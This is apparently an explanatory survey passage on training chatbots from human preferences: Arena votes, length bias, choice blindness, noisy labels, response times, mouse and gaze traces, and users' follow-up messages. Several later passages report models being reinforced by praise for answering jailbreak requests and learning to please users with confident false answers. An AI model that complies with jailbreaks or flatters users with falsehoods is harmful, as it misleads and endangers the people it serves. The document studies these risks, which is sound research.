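Giving each model a single score relies on the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to one, then A must beat C at six to one, or about 86% of the time, even if no one has compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on the same log and expected it to fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model write similar answers, so a vote between them depends on the few details that differ, while a vote between unrelated models depends more on taste.

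They added a multiplier $k$ to the gap between the scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

$k$ was set to 1 for unrelated models and came out at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. A $k$ of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

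The result for versions depends on only 17 pairs and on the treatment of ties, which are more common between related models. It falls to 1.21 in a model that keeps all the ties. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard, moving the average model by 2.2 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The effect matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. Such a lab would do better to collect votes that compare the two directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 of these were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points.

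### Length and formatting

A vote may also reward an answer for being long or neatly laid out. Arena's operators took this possibility seriously enough to introduce "style control" in August 2024. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \beta \cdot (x_A - x_B)$$

Here $x$ lists features such as length and the number of headings and bullet points, and the votes determine the weights $\beta$. The remaining scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers were alike in these features.

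Bakshi and colleagues found that the more two answers differed in length, the less closely votes followed the models' scores. The multiplier fell by 8% for each standard deviation of difference, as would happen if length itself influenced some votes. Reward models trained on human choices show a related pattern. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite two studies from 2024 in which longer answers often received higher scores.

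However, a reward model's scores are weak evidence about voters. When Wu trained a reward model on labels that were half right and half wrong, and so contained no information about anyone's preferences, its scores still tended to rise with length (rank correlation 0.39).

If people do vote for longer answers, they may have good reason. A correct answer to the passenger has to explain which delays qualify for a refund, which takes more words than "always". Style control would take away some of the credit that such an answer deserves. An experimenter could separate padding from substance by giving voters the same facts at two lengths, or in plain paragraphs and in bullet points. Without that comparison, a developer cannot tell how much of a higher win rate for long answers is bias.

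### Choice blindness

People are often wrong about the reasons for their choices. In a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People failed to notice 87% of the switches at the time, an effect called choice blindness, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected.

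Wu tried the same trick with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that developers use to train reward models. For half of the choices, a new page then showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of these pages per person showed the answer they had rejected. The page did not label the answer A or B or show the other answer.

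Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that they had not chosen this answer. Criticising the answer did not count. By this standard, people missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by content and checked the results by hand.

| Content of the justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States that the displayed answer was not the one chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
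| Matches the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the name Lucifer. After that answer was swapped for the one they had rejected, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" for details that appeared only there, even though it contained factual errors. Cases like this are a good reason to distrust overseers' written explanations of their choices, because they may be describing the text on the screen rather than their actual reasons.

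Failing to report a swap does not show that the first choice was arbitrary. To report one, a person has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, without seeing the other, and be willing to tell the researcher that something has gone wrong. Choosing the better answer requires neither. Participants were paid, and some may have noticed the mismatch but carried on. Nine people who had reported none of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

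The 69 justifications that matched the original choice are also hard to explain if the choices were purely arbitrary. These people described the merits of an answer that was no longer on the screen, so they must have retained something of their first judgment. Some may have written down the reasons they already had in mind without reading the second page properly.

Better evidence that the choices were noisy is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Over 1,000 independent choices, guessing would usually give between 47% and 53% agreement, so participants did slightly better than chance. But low agreement may come from real differences in taste as well as from careless clicking. The most direct test would be to show the same person the same pair a week later. Someone with a stable preference would repeat their choice much more often than the 50%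 expected from random choices. Wu leaves such a retest to future work.

### Wrong labels and the reward model

Wu's swaps came after the click, so they did not change the person's vote. An ordinary training pipeline records the click and makes no swap, so the 91% does not measure how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Wu tested the effect of wrong labels separately, using about 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels before training two reward models of different sizes.

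Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, for the smaller model (86 million parameters) and the larger one (2 billion). The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model put in the right order, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

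This is less alarming than it sounds, because the Bradley–Terry formula predicts much the same thing. Suppose that people prefer answer A with probability $p$ and that somebody reverses a random share $s$ of the labels. A then wins with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If 80% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are reversed, A still wins 68% of the time. The score gap that fits the labels falls by nearly half, from 1.39 to 0.75, but a perfectly trained reward model would still score A higher. The smaller gap correctly reflects the labels' lower reliability.

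Other measurements do point to damage. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, although its accuracy had fallen by less than a point. Some of these changes were improvements, and some would probably occur in any retraining. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts. Judged by the model trained on the original labels, selection improved the responses less as the share of reversed labels rose, and not at all at 50%. Yet even the reward model trained on those meaningless labels gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

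Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, the reward signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs left most of it intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is therefore especially harmful, since close decisions should be the easiest to disturb. But real indecision should do much less harm than Wu's test, which systematically reversed every label in the group, because a voter who cannot decide between two answers will pick the worse one only about half the time.

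### What hesitation adds

Two people may cast the same vote although one was certain and the other almost chose differently. The time each took to decide may help to tell them apart. Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence for one option or the other until they have enough to choose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of this model to learn preferences from both choices and response times.

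Evidence starts at zero and changes according to

$$E(t) = v\,t + B(t)$$

where the drift $v$ is the difference in value between the two options and $B(t)$ is random noise whose variance grows by one per unit of time. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches $+a$ and the second if it reaches $-a$. A larger $a$ means a more cautious person. If the first option is the better one, the chance of choosing it is

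$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of $2av$. The mean decision time follows from a short argument. On average, the evidence at the moment of choice equals the drift multiplied by the mean time. It also equals $a$ multiplied by the mean signed choice, counting the first option as $+1$ and the second as $-1$. The mean signed choice is $2P-1 = \tanh(av)$, and therefore

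$$\text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av), \qquad \frac{\text{mean signed choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

| Difference in value ($v$) | Caution ($a$) | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Doubling the difference in value from 1 to 2 raises the share of correct choices from 88% to 98% and cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.48. Doubling it again raises the share by less than two percentage points but nearly halves the time. Hesitation therefore adds little for close decisions and is most informative when votes are nearly unanimous, because the vote share then barely changes with the size of the difference.

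Li and colleagues tested the idea in simulations built on three datasets of human decisions, and using response times led to fewer mistakes in finding the best option. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the method to neural networks and tested it on preferences between images. Their proofs for simpler models show that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as preferences become stronger, and that adding response times makes this growth much slower.

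Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make the bolder claim that a model can infer a new person's preferences from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. Their proof applies to a transformer with a single simplified layer. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the preferences from choices alone, given enough of them. Response times are therefore not essential, but they can reduce the number of choices needed, which is useful when a new user has made only a few.

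### Reading time and differences between people

The last row of the table shows why raw times are hard to use. A cautious person with $a = 2$ and a small difference in value chooses the better option as often as a less cautious person with twice the difference, but takes four times as long. Anyone who pooled their times would conclude that slow people have weak preferences.

Reading time is a bigger problem for chatbot answers. Response time includes both the time to take in the options and the time to decide between them. Li and colleagues assume that the time to take in the options is constant for each person, which is reasonable for two pictures. Sawarni and colleagues point out that in language tasks it may depend on the text. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes two and a half minutes. If the decision itself takes a few seconds, small differences in reading speed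 will hide it.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with both problems by comparing response times only within one person's answers. For text, it also sorts the pairs into eight groups by length and compares times only within a group. It uses the order of the times, not the number of seconds. If the same person took 20 seconds over one pair and 40 over another of similar length, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the larger score gap.

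For two such comparisons with score gaps $g_1$ (the faster) and $g_2$ (the slower), training tries to increase

$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, and it pushes both gaps to be positive, so that the preferred answer scores higher. The expression equals 0.49 when $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$, but 0.22 when the gaps are swapped, so training rewards the model for matching the order of the times. With only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

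On simulated data, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the standard method to do equally well. The simulated people decided faster when their preferences were stronger, so this tested the method but not its assumption that real people do the same. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset of text preferences from 227 crowdworkers, where response time was not a useful signal. They suggest this was because workers filling in the form also had to rate the strength of each preference, assess several qualities and write a justification, all of which took time.

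The same method did work on MultiPref with a better signal, agreement among annotators. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how far four annotators agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark for reward models rose by 3.0 percentage points. This requires four people per pair, whereas response time can be recorded without extra annotators. Hesitation might be more useful on a site where visitors only vote, but a visitor who takes a break halfway through an answer will look very undecided.

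### Mouse and gaze

Eye tracking can show what a person was doing during those minutes of reading. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of chatbot responses and chose between them. The participants read preferred and rejected responses differently. But laboratory eye trackers are expensive, and few chatbot users own one.

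Chang and colleagues used ordinary webcams and computer mice to track 59 online workers as they asked chatbots about topics they had heard of but did not know well. The dataset covers 1,336 tasks, and in 695 of them the workers compared two answers side by side. About ten times a second, the software recorded the mouse's position and where the worker seemed to be looking. The researchers used these traces to calculate features such as how far down each answer the worker had read and how long they had spent on it. They then trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on these features to predict which answer the worker preferred.

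Language models that saw only the text predicted the preference about 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the forest. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze. They were especially informative for long answers, because workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll.

The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. The test is fair only if the remaining fifth was not used to build the model. But the researchers had first trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 most useful features. Among many candidate features, some will match the workers' choices by chance, and selecting on all the data favours those that happen to match in the test pairs too.

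Their results include a version without this selection step, in which the forest used all the features and was right 60.7% of the time. So 5.3 of the 8.7 percentage points gained over text alone do not depend on the selection. Some of the remaining 3.4 points may also be real, since a forest can do better without useless features. Choosing the features afresh within each training set would show how much of that remainder is real.

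The remaining gain is plausible but uncertain. With 695 pairs, a 5.3-point difference is only about two standard errors if one treats the two accuracy figures as independent. Some features also cover the moments when workers were entering their preference, when pointer movements may reflect a choice already made. Because 27 people did 80% of the tasks, a stricter test would keep all of a worker's tasks in the same fold, so that the forest was always tested on workers it hadn't been trained on.

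Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions from the forest that used mouse data but not gaze data raised it by 0.35. These gains are harder to interpret because the forest that used both signals predicted preferences best but raised the score by only 0.19, and training on the workers' actual choices raised it by 0.11. A click comes with no estimate of confidence, so the researchers used a different training method for the actual choices, and the comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse traces are better than votes.

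The random forest learns from these signals what a person preferred, not what was correct. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further, and they would have missed many errors on these topics. In a small check with 30 prompts, Chang and colleagues asked other workers to search the web before rating the answers. Training with mouse and gaze data had made the answers significantly more relevant, but the improvement in factual accuracy was not statistically significant. A stranded passenger might well read the false promise of a refund to the end and then reread it, and a forest that predicted their preference perfectly would give that answer a high score.

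## What users write next in a conversation

Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so they can't vote between answers, but many write another message. A delayed passenger told that a refund is always due may thank the chatbot, ask whether a two-hour delay is long enough, or close the window and queue at the airline's desk. Thanks and questions stay in the log, where a developer can study them without asking the passenger for feedback.

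### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in users' replies into five kinds. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations with 25 language models. Excluding offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

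| Kind | What the passenger might write | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |
| Rephrasing | "I meant a delayed flight. Do I get my money back?" | 37 |
| Objection with correction | "No, two hours isn't long enough." | 18 |
| Objection without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? Even for two hours?" | 24 |

The four critical kinds of feedback outnumber praise by about ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings no practical benefit. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how many answers were bad.

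Objections are most useful when they include a correction, because the user specifies what to change. Requests for clarification are the hardest to interpret, since a curious user may ask for more detail about a good answer.

The list leaves out a sixth kind from earlier research, in which the user ignores an error and carries on. For example, a passenger might reply by asking where to claim the refund. Nothing in that message points to a mistake, so only a reader who already knows the refund rules could tell that it replies to a wrong answer.

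### How a language model finds feedback, and how often it errs

To search the whole log, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, the definitions of the five kinds of feedback and a full conversation. The model had to quote each piece of feedback and name its kind, and a script discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. This produced 173,859 examples.

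On the conversations labelled by hand, the model returned 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. It missed 43 of the 101 real cases and named the right kind of feedback in only 38 cases. When the researchers left out the definitions and simply asked for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693, and none matched the hand labels.

Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked and then whether they could build one on their own computer. The model called this a request for clarification, and the annotator called it a new question. People disagree about such cases too, and researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

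$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two people who agree on 80% of messages when chance alone would produce 50% agreement have a kappa of 0.6. The annotator and a colleague had a kappa of 0.65 when judging whether a message contained feedback.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations more densely, judging every user message after the first. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Feedback appeared in 68% of users' second messages and in 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth onward. People with a satisfactory answer have less reason to keep writing, which may explain part of the rise. The definition of feedback is also broad. It includes a request to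 label the axis of a chart, which many people would call the next step in the work. If nearly every late message counts as feedback, a developer learns little from the presence of feedback and has to look at its content.

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini as a feedback detector, with worked examples in its prompt. In whole conversations, it flagged 36% of the messages that contained feedback and 47% of those that did not. This is worse than flagging at random, since 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, compared with 67% of all messages. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better, but a developer would need hand-labelled conversations to find out.

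### Training on praise and complaints

The simplest way to use this feedback is to train a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they complained about. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 78% of comparisons. But the original had no training in conversation, and GPT-4 also preferred a version fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats in 75% of comparisons. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning to chat rather than from training on praised answers in particular.

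Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Many praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would partly train the model to answer requests it should refuse.

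Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers at a time. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on WildBench, whose requests are about five times as long and more complex.

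| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised three of the four scores on short questions and lowered all four on the longer ones. Vicuna's WildBench score ended below the 26.0 it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows such instructions less closely.

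Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini kept the structure and gaps of the older model's answer, which it was given whenever it was given the complaint. It would have avoided them by starting fresh. Adding rewrites made from the request and the old answer, without the complaint, would have separated the effect of the old answer from that of the complaint.

### Learning from hindsight

When a user complains, a chatbot can often correct its answer in the next message, but it makes the same mistake with the next user. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to make the correction permanent. The method is a form of self-distillation that uses the model as its own teacher and needs no labels or reward model.

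It starts with a conversation so far ($x$), the model's answer ($y$) and the user's follow-up ($o$). The researchers show the model the conversation again, this time with the follow-up added and an instruction to use it as a guide. The model does not write a new answer. Instead, the software goes through the original answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compares the probability that the model gives each token with and without the follow-up:

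$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ is everything in the answer before it. A positive $A_i$ means the token looks better in hindsight, and a negative one means it looks worse.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Given the complaint, "YES" is still a good token, but the model should have stopped there instead of adding a comma. If the complaint lowered the comma's probability from 60% to 5%, for instance, $A_i$ would be $\ln(0.05/0.60)$, or about −2.5, and training would make the model less likely to continue after "YES".

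The last step trains the model, without the follow-up, towards the probabilities it gave with the follow-up. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

where the bar means that the hindsight distribution stays fixed during each update. In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use $A_i$ as a reward for each token, which gives the same update on average. A complaint about tone can then change a few informal words in an email without penalising the rest of it, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score.

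The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier team had selected for signs of feedback. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B (SFT) | Olmo3-7B (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
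| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an AI judge. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro has an answer key. Most of the gains on IFEval and MMLU-Pro are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the rise from 80.2% to 80.4% amounts to one prompt, and Qwen3-8B's rise amounts to six. The 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to chance, but the same model got worse at mathematics and code.

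Selecting the conversations also raised scores. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7% on AlpacaEval instead of 51.9%, and its mathematics and code score fell to 13.4%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the method is doing something other than imitating them. A stricter control would be to shuffle the follow-ups randomly between conversations. If the gains remained, they could not have come from what the users wrote.

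Unrelated follow-ups did little harm in the examples the researchers examined. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 times 4, $A_i$ stayed close to zero throughout. But a change of subject sometimes counted as weak approval, so a passenger who believed the refund claim and then asked about hotels might slightly reinforce it.

This weakness follows from what the method optimises. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. That reward can be high for a false answer that pleases the user. They also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction, much as the jailbreakers in Liu and colleagues' logs tried to do with praise.

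A follow-up can also express one person's taste, or several things at once. Li, Pan and colleagues (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*, 2026) therefore split each message before training on it. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, because every good answer to that request would need it. A request for a cooking analogy goes to a separate component, which learns when such refinements are appropriate. If the user also asks for an unrelated poem, that part has no effect on training.

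### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues called user feedback a noisy learning signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual tests do not detect the improvements that user feedback brings.

They extracted complaints from real conversations and used a language model to keep the 47.9% that should apply to anyone who asked the same question. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the filter would remove that complaint. For 1,000 of the remaining cases, a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) each rewrote the original answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Both rewrites started from the original answer, which removes the confound in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

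An AI checker then decided whether each rewrite had resolved the issue. The complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

But when an AI judge compared the two rewrites directly, it more often preferred the one made without the complaint, for both models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then examined the cases where only the rewrite made with the complaint had fixed the issue. The judge chose that rewrite in 34% of the larger model's 215 cases and 54% of the smaller model's 274.

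These results are weaker than they look, because the checker counted an issue as resolved if the rewrite satisfied the complaint. This favored the rewriter that had read the complaint over the one that had to guess it. The checker would also count a rewrite as a success if it gave in to a passenger who wrongly objected that a two-hour delay does qualify for a refund.

Human agreement with the checker was also low, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 real cases. If the person and the checker each accepted about 60% of the rewrites, the average of the four success rates, they would have agreed on about 64% of cases, compared with 52% by chance. The smaller model's 27-point gain may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

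To have a more reliable record of what was wrong with each answer, the researchers planted errors in 2,000 good answers to hard questions. They reversed cause and effect, swapped names, inverted logical conditions or left out essential details, such as the part of a database command that limits which users it deletes. Humans agreed closely with the checker on these answers (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the larger model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 80.8%, according to the paper's tables.

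However, the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, in place of a real user, so the feedback always accurately described a real mistake. Real users are often vaguer. In a smaller test, simulated feedback stating only that the answer was wrong raised success by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one, so feedback seems to help even without a correction.

The planted errors also help explain the judge's choices. On real conversations, the judge saw the request and the two rewrites but not the complaint. If someone asked about houses and later explained that they meant apartments, the judge could not have known. Its low score on such cases shows that the complaint contained information missing from the request and is not evidence of poor judgment.

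The judge can in principle detect a planted error from the answer alone. When the error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the one without it at least 96% of the time. When it compared the larger model's two rewrites and only one had removed the error, it chose that one in just 54.6% of cases. The larger model had missed these errors without help, so they were probably harder than average. The rewrites also differed in many other ways, and those made without feedback changed the style more, which seems to have distracted the judge.

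This reply only partly answers Liu and colleagues, who had also used a reward model to compare answers rewritten with and without the complaint. On LMSYS, the answer that used the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model could not see the complaint and 48% when it could. Hiding the complaint clearly distorted the comparison, but revealing it brought the result only to about even. The reply also tested rewriting alone, without training a model on the results. A complaint can help repair the answer it refers to without improving answers for other people. The evidence on whether complaints improve those other answers consists of Liu and colleagues' mixed results and Kleine Buening and colleagues' mostly modest gains.

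### Errors that users can see

A follow-up is most informative when the user knows something the model did not. Users know best what they meant, so a reply such as "I meant apartments" is good evidence that the model misunderstood the request. A user who runs the model's code and pastes in the error message is reporting a test result. Users don't need training as evaluators to provide either kind of evidence.

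In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when users lack such knowledge. Small language models worked through simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model had accepted as successes after reading the user's reaction. In an online shop, the simulated customers knew whether they had received the right product. But when some of them warmly thanked the assistant for trying and said they would look elsewhere, an early version of the separate model mistook this for approval. Three of the five models stopped completing purchases after training on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night.

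Kongsilp then made the reader first check whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. With this change, the reader mistook 1.0% of surrenders and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five models stayed close to the level reached by training on true outcomes, but all four had declined badly by day 60, for reasons that are still unclear.

Reading reactions more accurately did not help in a customer-service simulation, where customers could not see the database that showed whether the assistant had done its job. One customer asked to cancel all their flights, thanked the assistant sincerely and left, but the assistant had not completed the task. The reader interpreted such thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training on reactions cut the share of test tasks that the larger of the two models completed from 23%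 to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so reactions were not the only problem. All the customers were simulated and the models were very small, but a passenger who thanks a chatbot for the false refund rule also cannot see that it has failed.

Such errors may be common. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI annotators examine 100,000 WildChat conversations. Of the conversations the annotators marked as failures, 79% contained no overt sign of a problem from the user, 12% were plainly visible failures, and the rest were mixed. In some of the failures with no overt sign, the user accepted an error that the chatbot had stated confidently. In others, the user left abruptly, or neither side noticed that the chatbot had answered a different question.

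The 79% overstates how often people stay silent when they have the chance to object, because 63% of conversations ended after a single answer and contained no follow-up. Among longer conversations, the figure was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also found that most failures remained invisible when they replaced old answers with ones from newer models, but they tested this only on single-message conversations, and no user saw the new answers. The annotators' judgments of what counted as a failure are also estimates, based on summaries of each conversation.

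The users who do object are not a random sample either. *A paradox of AI fluency*, a companion paper (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), reports that 59% of failures were visible among the most skilled users, compared with 12% among the least skilled. Part of this gap follows from how skill was defined, because the annotators counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill. Even so, a model trained on follow-ups will learn mostly from people who push back, and they tend to ask more complex questions than people who accept the answers they get.

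Developers can fill some of these gaps with a record of what happened afterwards. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a system that learns from both customers' later messages and whether they bought anything. A purchase shows that a recommendation succeeded even if the customer wrote nothing more, and a message may explain why a recommendation failed. Chatbot developers will rarely have such a record for advice that people act on elsewhere.

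## Thumbs, hearts and other one-tap reactions

Users who have nothing more to write to a chatbot can still tap a thumb or a heart next to its answer. Developers can find these reactions in a log without using a language model, and a popular chatbot collects enormous numbers of them. But users don't give a reason when they tap, and they don't react to most answers.

### The case for users over annotators

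Han and colleagues at Meta argue for using one-tap reactions because a chatbot's purpose is to serve its users. Companies usually train reward models on the choices of hired annotators who follow written guidelines. If the annotators' priorities differ from the users', they argue, training produces a chatbot that is good at satisfying annotators. For example, someone who wants company may care about a warmth that the guidelines don't mention. They call hearts a practical proxy and don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly.

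In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue against relying on expert raters. In much of today's training, an expert judges what an AI system proposes before anyone has tried it, which they call prejudgment. They argue that this limits performance because a system can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather use grounded rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton expect that to lead to better help than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

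This is an argument for learning from consequences, but users often click before they see any. A user who hearts a cake recipe has usually not baked it yet, so they are prejudging it just as the expert would, probably with less knowledge of baking. The passenger who hearts the false refund rule does so before facing the consequences at the airline's desk.

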